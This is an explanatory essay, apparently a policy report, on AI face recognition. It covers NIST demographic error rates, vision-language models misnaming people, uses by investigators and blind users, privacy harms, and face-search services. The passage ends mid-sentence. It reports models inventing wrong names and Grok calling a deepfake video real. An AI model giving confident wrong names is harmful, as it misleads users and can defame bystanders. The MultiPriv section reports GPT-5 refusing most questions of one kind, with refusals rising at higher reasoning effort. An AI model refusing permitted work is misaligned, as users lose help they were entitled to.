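NIST's 2019 study of face recognition algorithms used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases. Most algorithms produced more false matches for women than for men, and more for the old and the very young. False match rates were also higher for people from Africa and East Asia, except with some algorithms developed in Asia.

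Defenders of the technology had two replies. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, pointed out that some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. Most algorithms also missed black men less often than white men. The other reply was that false match rates were mostly low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledged that the rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline. But outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons within and between countries gave rates below 1 per cent, and one algorithm NIST used as an example had a rate of 0.025 per cent for black men.

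A rate of 0.025 per cent is low when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it, but a search compares a face with many others, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. If a list of celebrities included 1,000 black men and the operator kept the same threshold, the formula gives about a 22 per cent chance that an unlisted black man would match at least one of them. An operator would no doubt choose a stricter threshold for a search, but the gap between groups could remain.

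ITIF's point about the best algorithms is stronger, and NIST's later results support it in part. NIST's slides from December 2025 describe a search test with a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for East European women who weren't in the gallery returned somebody. In one result that NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or about 40 per cent. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

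The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so the East Asian women had over three times as many chances of a false match. After dividing out that difference, as NIST does for its own estimates, the gap in false matches is still roughly 60 to one per comparison.

NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches one woman to another once in 100,000 comparisons and one man to another once in 10 million, and never matches a woman to a man. About 18 per cent of women who aren't in the gallery would be falsely matched to someone in it, against 0.8 per cent of men, even though women are a minority of the gallery. A provider therefore can't protect a group from false matches just by listing few of its celebrities.

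The gaps are just as wide when NIST tests one pair of faces at a time. In June 2026 Grother was still presenting results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a threshold meant to give three false matches in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about one Polish pair in 24,000 and one Ghanaian pair in 1,550. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was one in 72.

Those figures come from well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, so bad photography doesn't explain them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces and, for some groups, to too few pictures of them in the training data. Poor photography does cause software to miss people, for example when the camera underexposes dark skin or sits too low for a tall person. A dark-skinned senator in a dim hall may go unnamed for that reason, while a private woman of the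 same background faces a higher risk of being mistaken for a celebrity.

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it can't adjust it for each person pictured. NIST therefore recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This protects private people in that group, but the software then misses more celebrities from every group. Choosing an algorithm with smaller gaps between groups avoids some of those misses, and NIST reports that some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019.

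### Models that guess from memory

A vision-language model that names people from memory has no list of known length and no threshold that an operator can set, so nobody can calculate its error rate from the formula. It can also invent names. OpenAI warned in 2023 that this could happen with people who are almost famous.

Deccan Herald reported that OpenAI's model once described buttons that did not exist on a remote control. Jonathan Mosen, the blind tester holding the remote, could check the buttons by touch, but he could not have checked a stranger's name that way.

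In a 2026 study, Shahgir and colleagues showed InternVL3.5 14B four pictures of each celebrity and recorded every wrong guess. The model correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, but never the footballer Lionel Messi or J-Hope, a singer in the South Korean group BTS. It identified Messi in one picture as Aaron Hernandez, an American football player convicted of murder. It gave four different names for J-Hope, including that of his bandmate Jungkook.

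| People shown | Pictures | Right name | Wrong name | "Unable to identify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, Trump, Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 East Asian celebrities | 68 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 9 | 65 | 10 |

When the model gave a name, it was wrong 88 per cent of the time. It also relied heavily on a few names. For example, it gave the name "Park Yohan" for ten of the 28 pictures of BTS's seven members.

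The researchers told the model to reply only with a sentence containing a name, which made guessing more likely. It might have admitted more often that it didn't know if an ordinary user had asked. The pictures were also computer-generated, with each set based on a single photograph, so some may have been poor likenesses. Larger commercial models do much better on famous faces, though in Max Woolf's tests several models still misnamed actors and a well-known man's wife.

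The results suggest that agreement across several pictures could substitute for a threshold. If a provider had let InternVL name a person only when it gave the same name for all four pictures, that rule would have kept the eight right answers for Obama and Trump, lost the one for Ronaldo and removed all 65 wrong names. But twenty-one celebrities are far too few to establish such a rule, and most users have only one picture. Asking about the same picture four times is a weaker test, since a model that mistakes a man for an actor because of his jaw may do so every time.

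The probe included only famous people, so it can't show how often InternVL would give a famous person's name to a private individual. But nothing in InternVL's answers suggests that it would reliably withhold a name. It gave wrong names to men it evidently did not recognise, and it would be no more likely to recognise a bystander than it was to recognise J-Hope.

### Unknown names and indistinguishable faces

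InternVL may have failed on J-Hope because few of its training captions named him. Or it may have been trained on plenty of captioned pictures of him but been unable to tell his face from those of other young Korean men. Having too little training data on a region's celebrities can produce the same wrong answer as being poor at telling faces from that region apart, but the two problems harm different people and need different remedies.

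Thin coverage mainly hurts users. Someone who asks about a Nigerian film star gets no answer or a guess, while someone who asks about a Hollywood actor gets a name. More captioned pictures or a gallery entry would help. Software that distinguishes faces poorly also hurts private people, because it confuses them with the celebrities they most resemble. If a provider adds 1,000 Nigerian actors to a gallery without making its software better at telling Nigerian faces apart, users can learn more actors' names, but private Nigerians could be mistaken for 1,000 more people. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, this adds about one percentage point to their risk of being misidentified.

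A tester can separate the two faults by asking a model whether two pictures show the same person before asking for a name. A model that matches two pictures of J-Hope but can't name him lacks the name. If it can't match them, the fault lies in how it represents the face. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) provides a standard matching test, with a protocol similar to those used for dedicated face recognition. Shahgir and colleagues ran a matching test on other models but left out InternVL because it recognized too few of the celebrities.

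InternVL's wrong answers were mostly Korean names for the Korean singers, and Japanese names for three of the four pictures of the video game designer Shigeru Miyamoto. The model apparently detected something about where the men came from and produced names to match. This pattern is consistent with thin coverage, but a model that could hardly tell the men apart might produce it too.

Studies of celebrity naming by region are small, and their results are mixed. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) found that LLaVA-NeXT, an open-weight model, named five of nine Western celebrities and none of the Asian ones. But Shahgir and colleagues found that models from the Qwen and Gemma families each recognised between 8 and 11 of the 14 East Asian men used in their matching test. They counted a man as recognised if the model named him in at least one of four pictures. In pilot tests, they had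 found that models recognised East Asian men more consistently than African men, but they published no figures for that comparison. Their final set contained no women.

Coverage therefore seems to vary between models, and a model's country of origin predicts it poorly. Google's Gemma did about as well on the East Asian men as Alibaba's Qwen, while InternVL, which is also Chinese, named none of the 17 it was shown. Larger models don't always recognise more people. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma recognised ten of the 14 men, and the 12-billion-parameter version recognised eight.

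Accuracy scores can hide how often a model names the wrong person. One multiple-choice question in *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand faces, shows the actress Alison Brie and offers four names. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 both chose another actress, Ashley Eckstein, while GPT-4o responded that it didn't know who the person was. The benchmark marked all three answers wrong. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a provider that wants to protect private people should count wrong names separately from refusals and answers of "I don't know". Otherwise, a model that always guesses could score higher than one that gives a name only when its confidence is high.

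### When a chatbot gives the wrong name in public

AI models can misidentify even famous people. In February 2026, Grok misidentified Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as Jimmy Kimmel, even though Mamdani's face had been in the news for months.

Grok corrected itself for a user who already knew the answer. If a user who doesn't know posts the library bystander's picture with an actor's name on it, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone who knows either man sees it.

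Asking a model again sometimes reveals that its answer was a guess, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro and the obscured picture of Leonardo DiCaprio. Repeating a query is less revealing with dedicated face recognition software, which normally computes the same template from the same picture each time. Amazon's celebrity tool, which mistook a suspected murderer for Bob Ross, would probably have made the same mistake however often the reporters submitted the picture.

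## What journalists, investigators and blind users need

In August 2025 a reporter at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, was investigating TikTok accounts that spread misinformation through AI-generated presenters. The presenters appeared to be deepfakes, synthetic videos of real people, but the reporter recognised only some of them. Google Lens often returned the message "Results for people are limited", and the reporter had to leave several of the faces out of the article.

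A fame exemption should help with this kind of work, because people who make deepfakes often use a well-known face, but it can't ensure that a tool gives the right name. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google Search, gave results more readily than Lens but made more mistakes. It misidentified Jorge Ramos, a former anchor at the Spanish-language network Univision, as CNN's Anderson Cooper, who looks little like him. Ramos would count as a public figure under almost any definition, so the exemption would have covered him, but the reporter would still have received the wrong name.

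### Tests on news pictures

Indicator then ran more than 100 tests on Lens, AI Mode, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. The reporter wanted to know whether these tools could replace dedicated face search services, which are usually more accurate at identifying people but often have unclear ownership. Silverman (2025), in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, sent questions to nine such services and received replies from four. Some would not say who owned them, and one is based in Iran. An investigator who uploads a suspect's or source's face may not know who else will see it.

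The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested seven chatbots on ten photographs that news agencies had published. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 per cent, gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did so just over a quarter of the time. Most of the chatbots searched for a written description of the picture, which is a poor way to find one particular photograph. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

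The study was mainly about where pictures came from, but one of its ten pictures showed Pope Leo XIV in the Vatican in May 2025. Most of the chatbots recognised the place but named the wrong pope, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, which led them to the wrong date and photographer. The researchers suspect that the training data held far fewer pictures of Leo than of his predecessors. If so, a fame exemption works worst for newly famous people, who are often the ones in the news.

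Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a different fault. When the British fact-checkers ran stills from misleading videos they had already investigated through Google Lens, the AI summaries were wrong about at least ten clips. Four summaries repeated the false claim that had circulated with the clip. One described a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, as asylum seekers at Dover. Google replied that the summaries rarely invent things and that the visual search had picked up posts with false captions. An assistant that takes names from captions could pass on a false name from a viral post in the same way.

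Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Both companies have since released newer models, so the count is a poor guide to how often today's assistants fail.

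One of the errors still matters for the argument about deepfakes. Grok said that an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer answering criticism of the government was real. An assistant that names Starmer in such a video correctly identifies the face, but a user may take the name as confirmation that he said the words. The name helps a fact-checker, who can look for the original speech or ask Starmer's office. For other users, the assistant would have to add that a recognisable face is not evidence that the person was filmed.

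### How an investigator confirms a name

A hit from a face search gives an investigator a candidate to check. Suppose a database holds ten million faces, and the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a million. A search will return about ten wrong people, plus the right one if he is in the database. If one person in a thousand in the database served in the suspect's military unit, keeping only the candidates who served there cuts the expected number of wrong people from ten to 0.01. But this estimate holds only if members of the unit look no more like the suspect than anybody else does. If the unit recruits heavily from one region, some of the lookalikes may well have served in it too.

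Two videos that circulated on pro-Kremlin channels in July 2022 showed soldiers in Russian uniform torturing and killing a Ukrainian prisoner of war. Several media outlets misidentified the main perpetrator. The Insider's *Case closed* explains how its reporters, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, found him.

They began with his wide-brimmed hat with a seashell pattern, his black bracelet, and the white Iranian-made car behind him, which had a "Z" sprayed on the door. At least five other videos showed a man with the same hat and bracelet, and one also showed the car. Two of these videos were Russian state media reports from a chemical plant in Severodonetsk, and they showed his face much more clearly.

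A first face search produced a social media profile with a score of 55 per cent, which the reporters considered too low. They then identified another member of the group and went through his contacts until they found a photograph of fighters from the same battalion. A man in a cap in the middle of the photograph looked very much like the man in the hat. A search for his face returned the same profile, this time at 73 per cent. In their experience, a score above 70 on that service left no doubt.

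However, the 73 per cent figure was for the profile and the man in the cap. To link him to the man in the hat, the reporters still relied on their own judgement that the two looked alike. Searching in the other direction helped more. When they uploaded a 2019 picture from the candidate's Facebook page to PimEyes, the results included frames from the reports at the chemical plant.

Next the reporters looked for evidence that didn't depend on the candidate's face. He had once posted a notice about a lost driving licence with two phone numbers, so they called him. He denied torturing anyone and said somebody had doctored the video, but he repeatedly confirmed that he was the man filmed at the plant. The Insider acknowledged that, until he confirmed this, two similar-looking men could have served in the battalion. The candidate also mentioned a sanatorium where he had heard the torture took place.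 Bellingcat matched a manhole, a split tree and cracks in the kerb there to the video.

Face comparison can also be the last step in an investigation. *How AI Cracked an 84-Year WWII Mystery* (2025) describes how the historian Jürgen Matthäus identified an SS man about to shoot a Jewish prisoner beside a mass grave in a well-known photograph. An officer's diary helped him place the scene in Berdychiv, Ukraine, on 28 July 1941. After he published these findings, a reader wrote that family letters suggested the gunman was his wife's uncle, Jakobus Onnen. Bellingcat volunteers then compared the photograph with family pictures, and Matthäus put the match at about 99 per cent. That score is more convincing than the same score from a search of millions of faces, because the letters had already singled out one man.

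### Whether to publish

Investigators who are fairly sure of a name still have to decide whether to print it and how firmly to state it. Bellingcat's *The Man in the Matching Uniform* (2024) examined a photograph from Syria of a man holding a severed head. The investigators matched the arrangement of camouflage patches on his uniform to that on a uniform a Russian paramilitary commander wore in several pictures. They concluded that the uniforms were the same, but wrote only that it was "possible" the man was the commander, since somebody else could have worn the uniform.

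Decoherence Media, a non-profit outlet, had to make such decisions hundreds of times. It ran 25,000 images from the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein through Amazon's Rekognition for about $200. Its co-founder, Tristan Lee, told Indicator that he chose cautious settings because leaving a person unnamed was much better than giving the wrong name. He then looked through all the pictures by hand. The project removed every woman with any sign of being a victim, and didn't try to identify young women with no other clear connection to Epstein. It made an exception for three women who had credible claims of abuse against him but had also played key roles in his operation. An assistant that answers from a single picture would have none of this background.

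Many people skipped these steps after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. When the FBI released pictures of two suspects, Reddit and Twitter users thought one looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*. A tweet then seemed to provide official confirmation by claiming that Boston police had named two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Tripathi.

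The confirmation was false. Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had mentioned somebody called Mulugeta on the police radio in an unrelated matter and spelled the name as "M as in Mike". Nobody on the radio had mentioned Tripathi. Reporters from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters nevertheless called his family that night, and his sister missed 58 calls between three and four in the morning. The FBI named the real suspects a few hours later. Tripathi had killed himself a month before the bombing.

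Checking the recording of the police radio or waiting until morning would have exposed the mistake. Poynter reported that a general manager at Reddit apologised for the "online witch hunts". But the professionals who rang the family had acted on the same rumour.

### People no model has learned

The torturer in the hat and Onnen, who died in 1943, were not famous, and neither are most people whom investigators struggle to identify. Reuters used face recognition, social media and court documents to identify more than 30 convicts who had fought for the Russian mercenary group Wagner, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2023). Bellingcat named several masked US Border Patrol agents who had acted violently in 2025, according to its entry on the Online Journalism Awards site. An exemption for famous people covers none of them, and a vision-language model probably hadn't learned most of their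 names anyway.

Investigators can sometimes identify a person almost without using his face. Bellingcat's *Unmasking Maskov* (2025) identified the man behind a clothing brand that glorifies Wagner, although he had blurred his face in a recent picture. The brand's YouTube page listed an email address that also appeared next to his full name in Russia's company register. Leaked customer databases gave his birthday, which matched the day the brand congratulated its pseudonymous founder. His tattoos and grey-and-blue shoes linked him to other pictures. When Bellingcat contacted him, he admitted he had served with Wagner and delivered equipment to another paramilitary group.

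An assistant that can recognize only famous faces could mislead an investigator. *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, recounts how US and British media described a man in uniform as a retired Russian general called back to fight in Ukraine. Fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack used facial recognition software, which found no match for him but identified two other people in the photograph. Further research showed that he was a former border guard. A model that could recognize generals but not border guards might have supported the false story.

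Assistants can help investigators in other ways, most of them compatible with a blanket refusal to name people in photos. In the Tow Center's tests, most models could read out-of-focus signs in a picture of a Los Angeles protest and use them to find the exact location. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots sometimes notice details of buildings or vegetation that he might miss. He can check their suggestions against a map or a street-level photograph. GIJN also describes how software can follow one unnamed person through hours of footage, which an investigator might want to do for the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

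Investigators would also benefit from an assistant that could check whether two pictures show the same person, which GPT-4V refused to do. This would have been relevant in both the torture case and the Onnen case. But a stalker could use it to test a guess about a stranger, and vision-language models are worse at matching faces than dedicated software. A newsroom that already has a possible name for the person pictured would do better with a dedicated one-to-one face-matching tool.

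### What blind users asked for

In March 2023, Be My Eyes began testing its GPT-4-based image assistant with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including themselves, people they met and people in social media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

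Blind users mostly ask for descriptions. When the Be My Eyes assistant stopped describing faces in the summer of 2023, the company's *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) told users that it was not asking for identification, which raised legal questions that would take longer to resolve. The company wanted users to be able to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs. OpenAI went further and said it hoped to match what sighted people can do, but the published feedback doesn't show how many testers wanted names, or whose.

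The comparison with sighted people is still a useful standard. At a party, a sighted guest can see who is smiling, read name badges and recognise her friends. She may also recognise a senator, but she can't name a stranger by looking at him. Equal access therefore supports describing everyone, reading badges aloud, and naming famous people and the user's acquaintances, but not naming strangers. An exemption only for famous people would cover the senator but leave out friends and neighbours, whom most people meet far more often.

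A private gallery would come closer to what a sighted guest can do. The user would enrol friends and relatives, preferably with their agreement, and the phone would compare new faces only with theirs. Suppose she enrols 50 people and the software wrongly accepts one comparison in 10,000. With so short a list, it would mistake a stranger for someone on it only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

If the software mistakes a stranger for a friend, a blind user may be briefly embarrassed at a party, but at her front door the mistake could lead her to let the stranger in. OpenAI reports that Be My Eyes told users not to rely on its assistant for safety, for example when checking food for allergens or crossing a street. The same warning should apply to identifying visitors. The software could say "This may be Anna" and suggest that the user ask the visitor to speak.

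The gallery raises some of the same legal problems as other face matching, since the phone would briefly compute templates for strangers too. But it would display only names the user had entered herself. Someone who enrolled a picture of a woman he didn't know on a train would not learn who she was, though he might use the phone to spot her again. Asking each friend to confirm from her own phone would prevent that, unlike a limit on the number of enrolments, but it would be less convenient.

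### Access for journalists

Providers could keep a strict rule for the public and relax it for people with a good reason to want names. Face search companies already do something like this. Clearview AI serves only law enforcement, while PimEyes is open to almost anyone, as the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* notes. PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, still treats some users differently. According to InsideHook's *You Can Now Search Faces on the Internet With Disturbing Accuracy*, he blocked users in Russia, approved of journalists using the site to identify people who stormed the Capitol, and was willing to let Ukrainians and the Red Cross search for missing people for free.

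Many people would agree with those choices, but the block on Russia also shuts out a reporter there who is investigating war crimes. An approval system run by a larger company doesn't guarantee access either. Bellingcat's *Berlin Assassination* (2021) used Microsoft's Azure face tool to compare a murder suspect with pictures from a wedding album, and the name came from a marriage certificate. Microsoft has since made customers apply for its face recognition, so investigators would need its permission to repeat the comparison with that tool.

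European law gives journalists some protection from such restrictions, but only from those in data protection law. Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to make exemptions for journalism where necessary. These exemptions can lift Article 9's limits on biometric data. Each country writes its own exemptions, so a search that is lawful for a newspaper in one country may be unlawful in another.

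The GDPR's exemption for journalism depends on what someone does with the data, not on their job title. In *Satamedia* (2008), the European Court of Justice described journalism as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, whoever does it. In *Buivids* (2019), it held that a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube might qualify, even though he was not a professional journalist. The court added that not everything people post online is journalism. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which had a similar exemption.

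A newspaper that runs its own face search for a story could plausibly rely on Article 85. The provider of a general assistant would find this harder, because most of its users aren't doing journalism and it can't tell from a photograph which of them are. A journalist with a lawful purpose may also still be using an unlawful tool. GIJN warns that, according to some legal advice, most of the face search services it lists conflict with the GDPR.

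Checking press cards would be simple but would select the wrong people. The crews that filmed the torturer at the chemical plant worked for Russian state media and could presumably have shown cards, while the Bellingcat volunteers who compared Onnen's pictures might have had none. KSL NewsRadio's *Citizen journalists, citizen sleuths helping to unravel the tangle of Epstein documents* (2026) describes hundreds of amateurs working through the Epstein files, among them a mother of four in New Jersey. Such crowds can find what journalists miss, but they can also ruin reputations on a hunch, as University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power* points out. The Tripathi case shows that professionals can be just as careless. A press card also doesn't show that a particular search is legitimate, since a reporter could easily be looking up a former partner instead of a suspect.

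Asking for the purpose of each search fits Article 85 better. But a reporter would have to tell a technology company whom she is investigating, possibly months before publication, and the company could not verify her account. One compromise would be to approve news organisations instead of individuals. An editor would authorise each search and keep a record, and an outside auditor, bound to secrecy, would later check a sample. Large newsrooms could manage this more easily than an outlet like Decoherence, where one person did much of the work.

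Even a well-run scheme would achieve little if it only switched off the assistant's refusal. If a verified reporter uploaded a still of the man in the hat, the assistant would say "I don't know" or guess, because the model would probably not have learned his face. To give her a useful lead, the provider would have to connect the assistant to a gallery of millions of private people's pictures. The provider would then be running a face search engine like PimEyes and relying on its own vetting to stop everyone else from using it.

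## What harm a name does, and whether refusal prevents it

Vetting users is worthwhile only if some of them could do real damage with a name. Understanding AI gives the example of a young woman who meets a stranger at a bar and declines to give him her number. Before face search, he had no way to trace her once she left. Now he could photograph her, find her name and turn up at her home or workplace the next day.

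Hundreds of people may see a private individual's face on an ordinary day and learn nothing else about her. With her name, any one of them could look up her employer, her accounts and perhaps her address. A senator's name and career are already public, so a user who learns that she is the woman speaking at a press conference gains little that he couldn't have read in the programme.

For the senator, the danger comes from what the picture shows. Naming her in a photo taken outside a clinic or in a hospital waiting room reveals something about her health, and naming her in a photo taken at dinner reveals whom she meets. If the user took the photo a minute ago, he also learns where she is now, which matters if he has been sending her threats. A private person can be harmed through both the picture and her name, since a stranger who photographs her outside a clinic may learn about her health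 and use her name to find where she lives.

Google already applies somewhat different rules in different settings. According to Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*, when someone takes a picture with Google's new camera glasses, their phone blurs bystanders' faces before the picture reaches Gemini. But Gemini named Obama and Zuckerberg when Woolf uploaded photographs of them. Google may have had other reasons for the difference, but the glasses should have the stricter rule, because a live picture of whoever is nearby is more dangerous than an old campaign photograph.

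The assistant can only judge the setting from what it sees. A user can crop the clinic's sign out of the picture before uploading it and still remember where he took it. A rule about settings therefore protects the senator mainly from careless users and from people who find the picture online without knowing where it came from.

Answers to follow-up questions are easier to control. An assistant can name the senator at the lectern and then decline to say where she lives or which school her children attend. That works less well for the woman at the bar. By the time the man asks for her address, he already has her name and can search for it online, so for a private person the assistant has to withhold the name itself.

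### From a name to an address

*MultiPriv* measured how well models link one personal fact to another. The researchers invented 40 people and made ten linked pictures for each, including portraits and documents. One question gives the date of an abdominal ultrasound and asks for the patient's home address. To answer, the model must read the patient's name on the medical report, find a vehicle licence in the same name and copy the address from it. Another question shows a separate portrait and asks which of the supplied names belongs to it.

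On the English questions that required following a chain of documents, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 82 per cent of the steps and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed only about a third. The reasons apparently differed, since GPT-5 often refused and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did.

| Task, in English | GPT-5 refused | Claude Sonnet 4 refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash refused | Gemini 2.5 Pro refused |
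|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two pictures concern the same person | 27% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Infer one private fact from another | 93% | 36% | 5% | 1% |
| Match a face or detail to a person, or follow a chain of documents | 34–39% | 0–8% | 0–10% | 0–3% |
| Link a document to a written profile | 11% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The first two rows correct an apparent labelling error. The published table has them the other way round, which would mean that Claude refused 36 per cent of the same-person questions and still answered 85 per cent of them correctly. The third row gives ranges because the columns for its two tasks may also be swapped.

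GPT-5 refused almost every question of the second kind, such as whether a named woman's test results indicated an illness. It refused far fewer of the questions that led to somebody's address, though refusing those matters more to a person worried about a stalker. GPT-5 was also much more likely than GPT-4V to say whether two pictures showed the same person.

When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 91 per cent of the time across English and Chinese, so its low scores came mostly from refusal rather than inability. The refusal rate rose with reasoning effort, a setting that has nothing to do with privacy. GPT-5 refused 30 per cent of the questions at low effort, 50 per cent at medium and 68 per cent at high. A developer who chooses low effort to save money therefore also gets a model that refuses less often.

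The test makes the task easier than it would be for the man from the bar, because the researchers supplied all the documents. Someone who already has a stranger's medical report and vehicle licence has little need for an assistant. The researchers left out web search, which is how a real user would get such material, and they have not tested any of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the second half of 2026. With only 40 invented people, the test is decent evidence that models can combine personal facts, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone uses them to do it.

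### What face-search engines offer

A common objection to refusal is that it achieves nothing, because users can get the name elsewhere. Several services make this easy. PimEyes describes itself as "available for everyone" and promises results in under five seconds. It presents itself as a way for people to find their own pictures online, and lets people opt out of the results.

The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces") that a user needs only one picture and a few ticked boxes to search for a face on PimEyes. PimEyes returns similar faces with links to the pages where it found them, and those pages often give a name or an employer. A subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, or about one and a half cents per search for someone who uses them all.

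FaceCheck.ID openly offers to "find anyone online", with results from social media, news sites and police mugshots. It also suggests that people check whether an online date is who he claims to be, a case in which a name can protect someone. FaceSearch gives new users two free searches, and its cheapest paid plan is $5 a week.

European law has not shut down PimEyes. The AI Act's ban on scraped face databases seems to fit PimEyes closely, but each country first had to appoint an authority to enforce the ban. Germany appointed the Bundesnetzagentur, its telecommunications and energy regulator, only in the summer of 2026. Netzpolitik.org thinks PimEyes very probably relies on the banned technique, but PimEyes advertises that it complies with the GDPR.

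Clearview AI has a huge image database but very few customers. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article, puts the database at more than 60 billion images in May 2025, twice what the company claimed in 2023. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that a lawyer for the company counted 236 clients, all of them police, military, security or similar bodies. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop offering the service to individuals anywhere in the United States, so the man from the bar can't use it if an assistant refuses him.

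Clearview's legal position is unsettled. Britain's data regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents. A tribunal ruled that British data law didn't apply to the company, a higher tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Clearview says the deletion order would put it out of business. In the EU, Lupa.cz argues that Clearview meets none of the GDPR's exceptions for biometric data, and notes that it has not appointed the EU representative the regulation requires.

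In July 2026, a US federal appeals court threw out a settlement that would have given the people in Clearview's database a 23 per cent stake in the company. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that the judges objected to giving people in Illinois ten shares each and people in most other states only one. The settlement would not have stopped Clearview from collecting more faces.

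The harm from these services is harder to document than their existence. Netzpolitik.org quotes a warning from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that PimEyes invites stalking and intimidation. The danger is obvious from how the service works, but the warning doesn't include a count of victims.

### Camera glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students used PimEyes with Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses to identify strangers on the Boston subway, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life* adds that their system displayed the strangers' home addresses. Meta responded that a small light on the frame signals when the glasses are recording.

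The demonstration supports the objection to refusal, because the glasses supplied only the camera, and a refusal by Meta's assistant would not have stopped the students. But the students had to build the system themselves, and most people curious about a fellow passenger will not do that. If the glasses came with face recognition, a wearer would need neither the skill nor a subscription.

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers of its smart glasses identify people through its AI assistant. According to MacRumors, Meta was discussing whether to name people the wearer already knew through its platforms and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Wearers would not be able to look up just anyone. Nextpit includes public figures among the people Meta might prioritize.

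These two options are very different. Naming the wearer's own contacts would mostly help people who forget faces or can't see them, and Meta had planned to release the feature first at a conference for blind people. Naming everyone with a public account would be a very broad exemption. The library's bystander may have left his Instagram account open so that his cousins could see pictures of his dog. Making his pictures public doesn't make him a public figure, and it gives a stranger on a train no better reason to know his name. Understanding AI argues for a law that would let people use face recognition on those they already know but not on total strangers. Such a law would allow only the first option.

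In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* described the unreleased code in more detail. The app containing it had over 50 million downloads. If Meta had switched the feature on, the phone would have compared each face the glasses captured with templates stored on the phone, and alerted the wearer to any match. It would also have cropped the faces it didn't recognise and saved them in a folder marked "pending". A bystander's picture would therefore have ended up on a stranger's phone even if the system never found his name, whereas some other systems delete a template as soon as it fails to match.

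WIRED could not tell whose templates the phone would hold, although Meta could send the app updates to them. Meta replied that it was only exploring such features and was "not building a central face database", as quoted in Futurism's *Pure Advocacy-Driven Click Bait*. Meta executives called WIRED's story misleading because nobody could use the feature. The next day Meta released a version of the app without the code, WIRED reported.

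Parents and children in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that Meta had used their Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the feature. Meta called the suit meritless and said it had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

By early December Meta had still not launched face recognition on its glasses. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that a senior European Commission official warned that some biometric features in such glasses could be illegal. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond has asked a court to order changes to the glasses or ban their sale. It says it found that recognisable faces reached Meta's servers when wearers asked the assistant questions, although Meta had said it obscured them first. Meta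 denies processing data unlawfully, and the court is due to rule by 24 December.

### How much a refusal prevents

Whether the existence of other tools makes refusal pointless depends on how many people would use them. Suppose that A users ask an assistant to name a private stranger, and that it can do so correctly with probability p. Of the users who get no name, a share s try a face-search engine, which succeeds with probability q. If the assistant answers when it can, the share of users who end up with a name is

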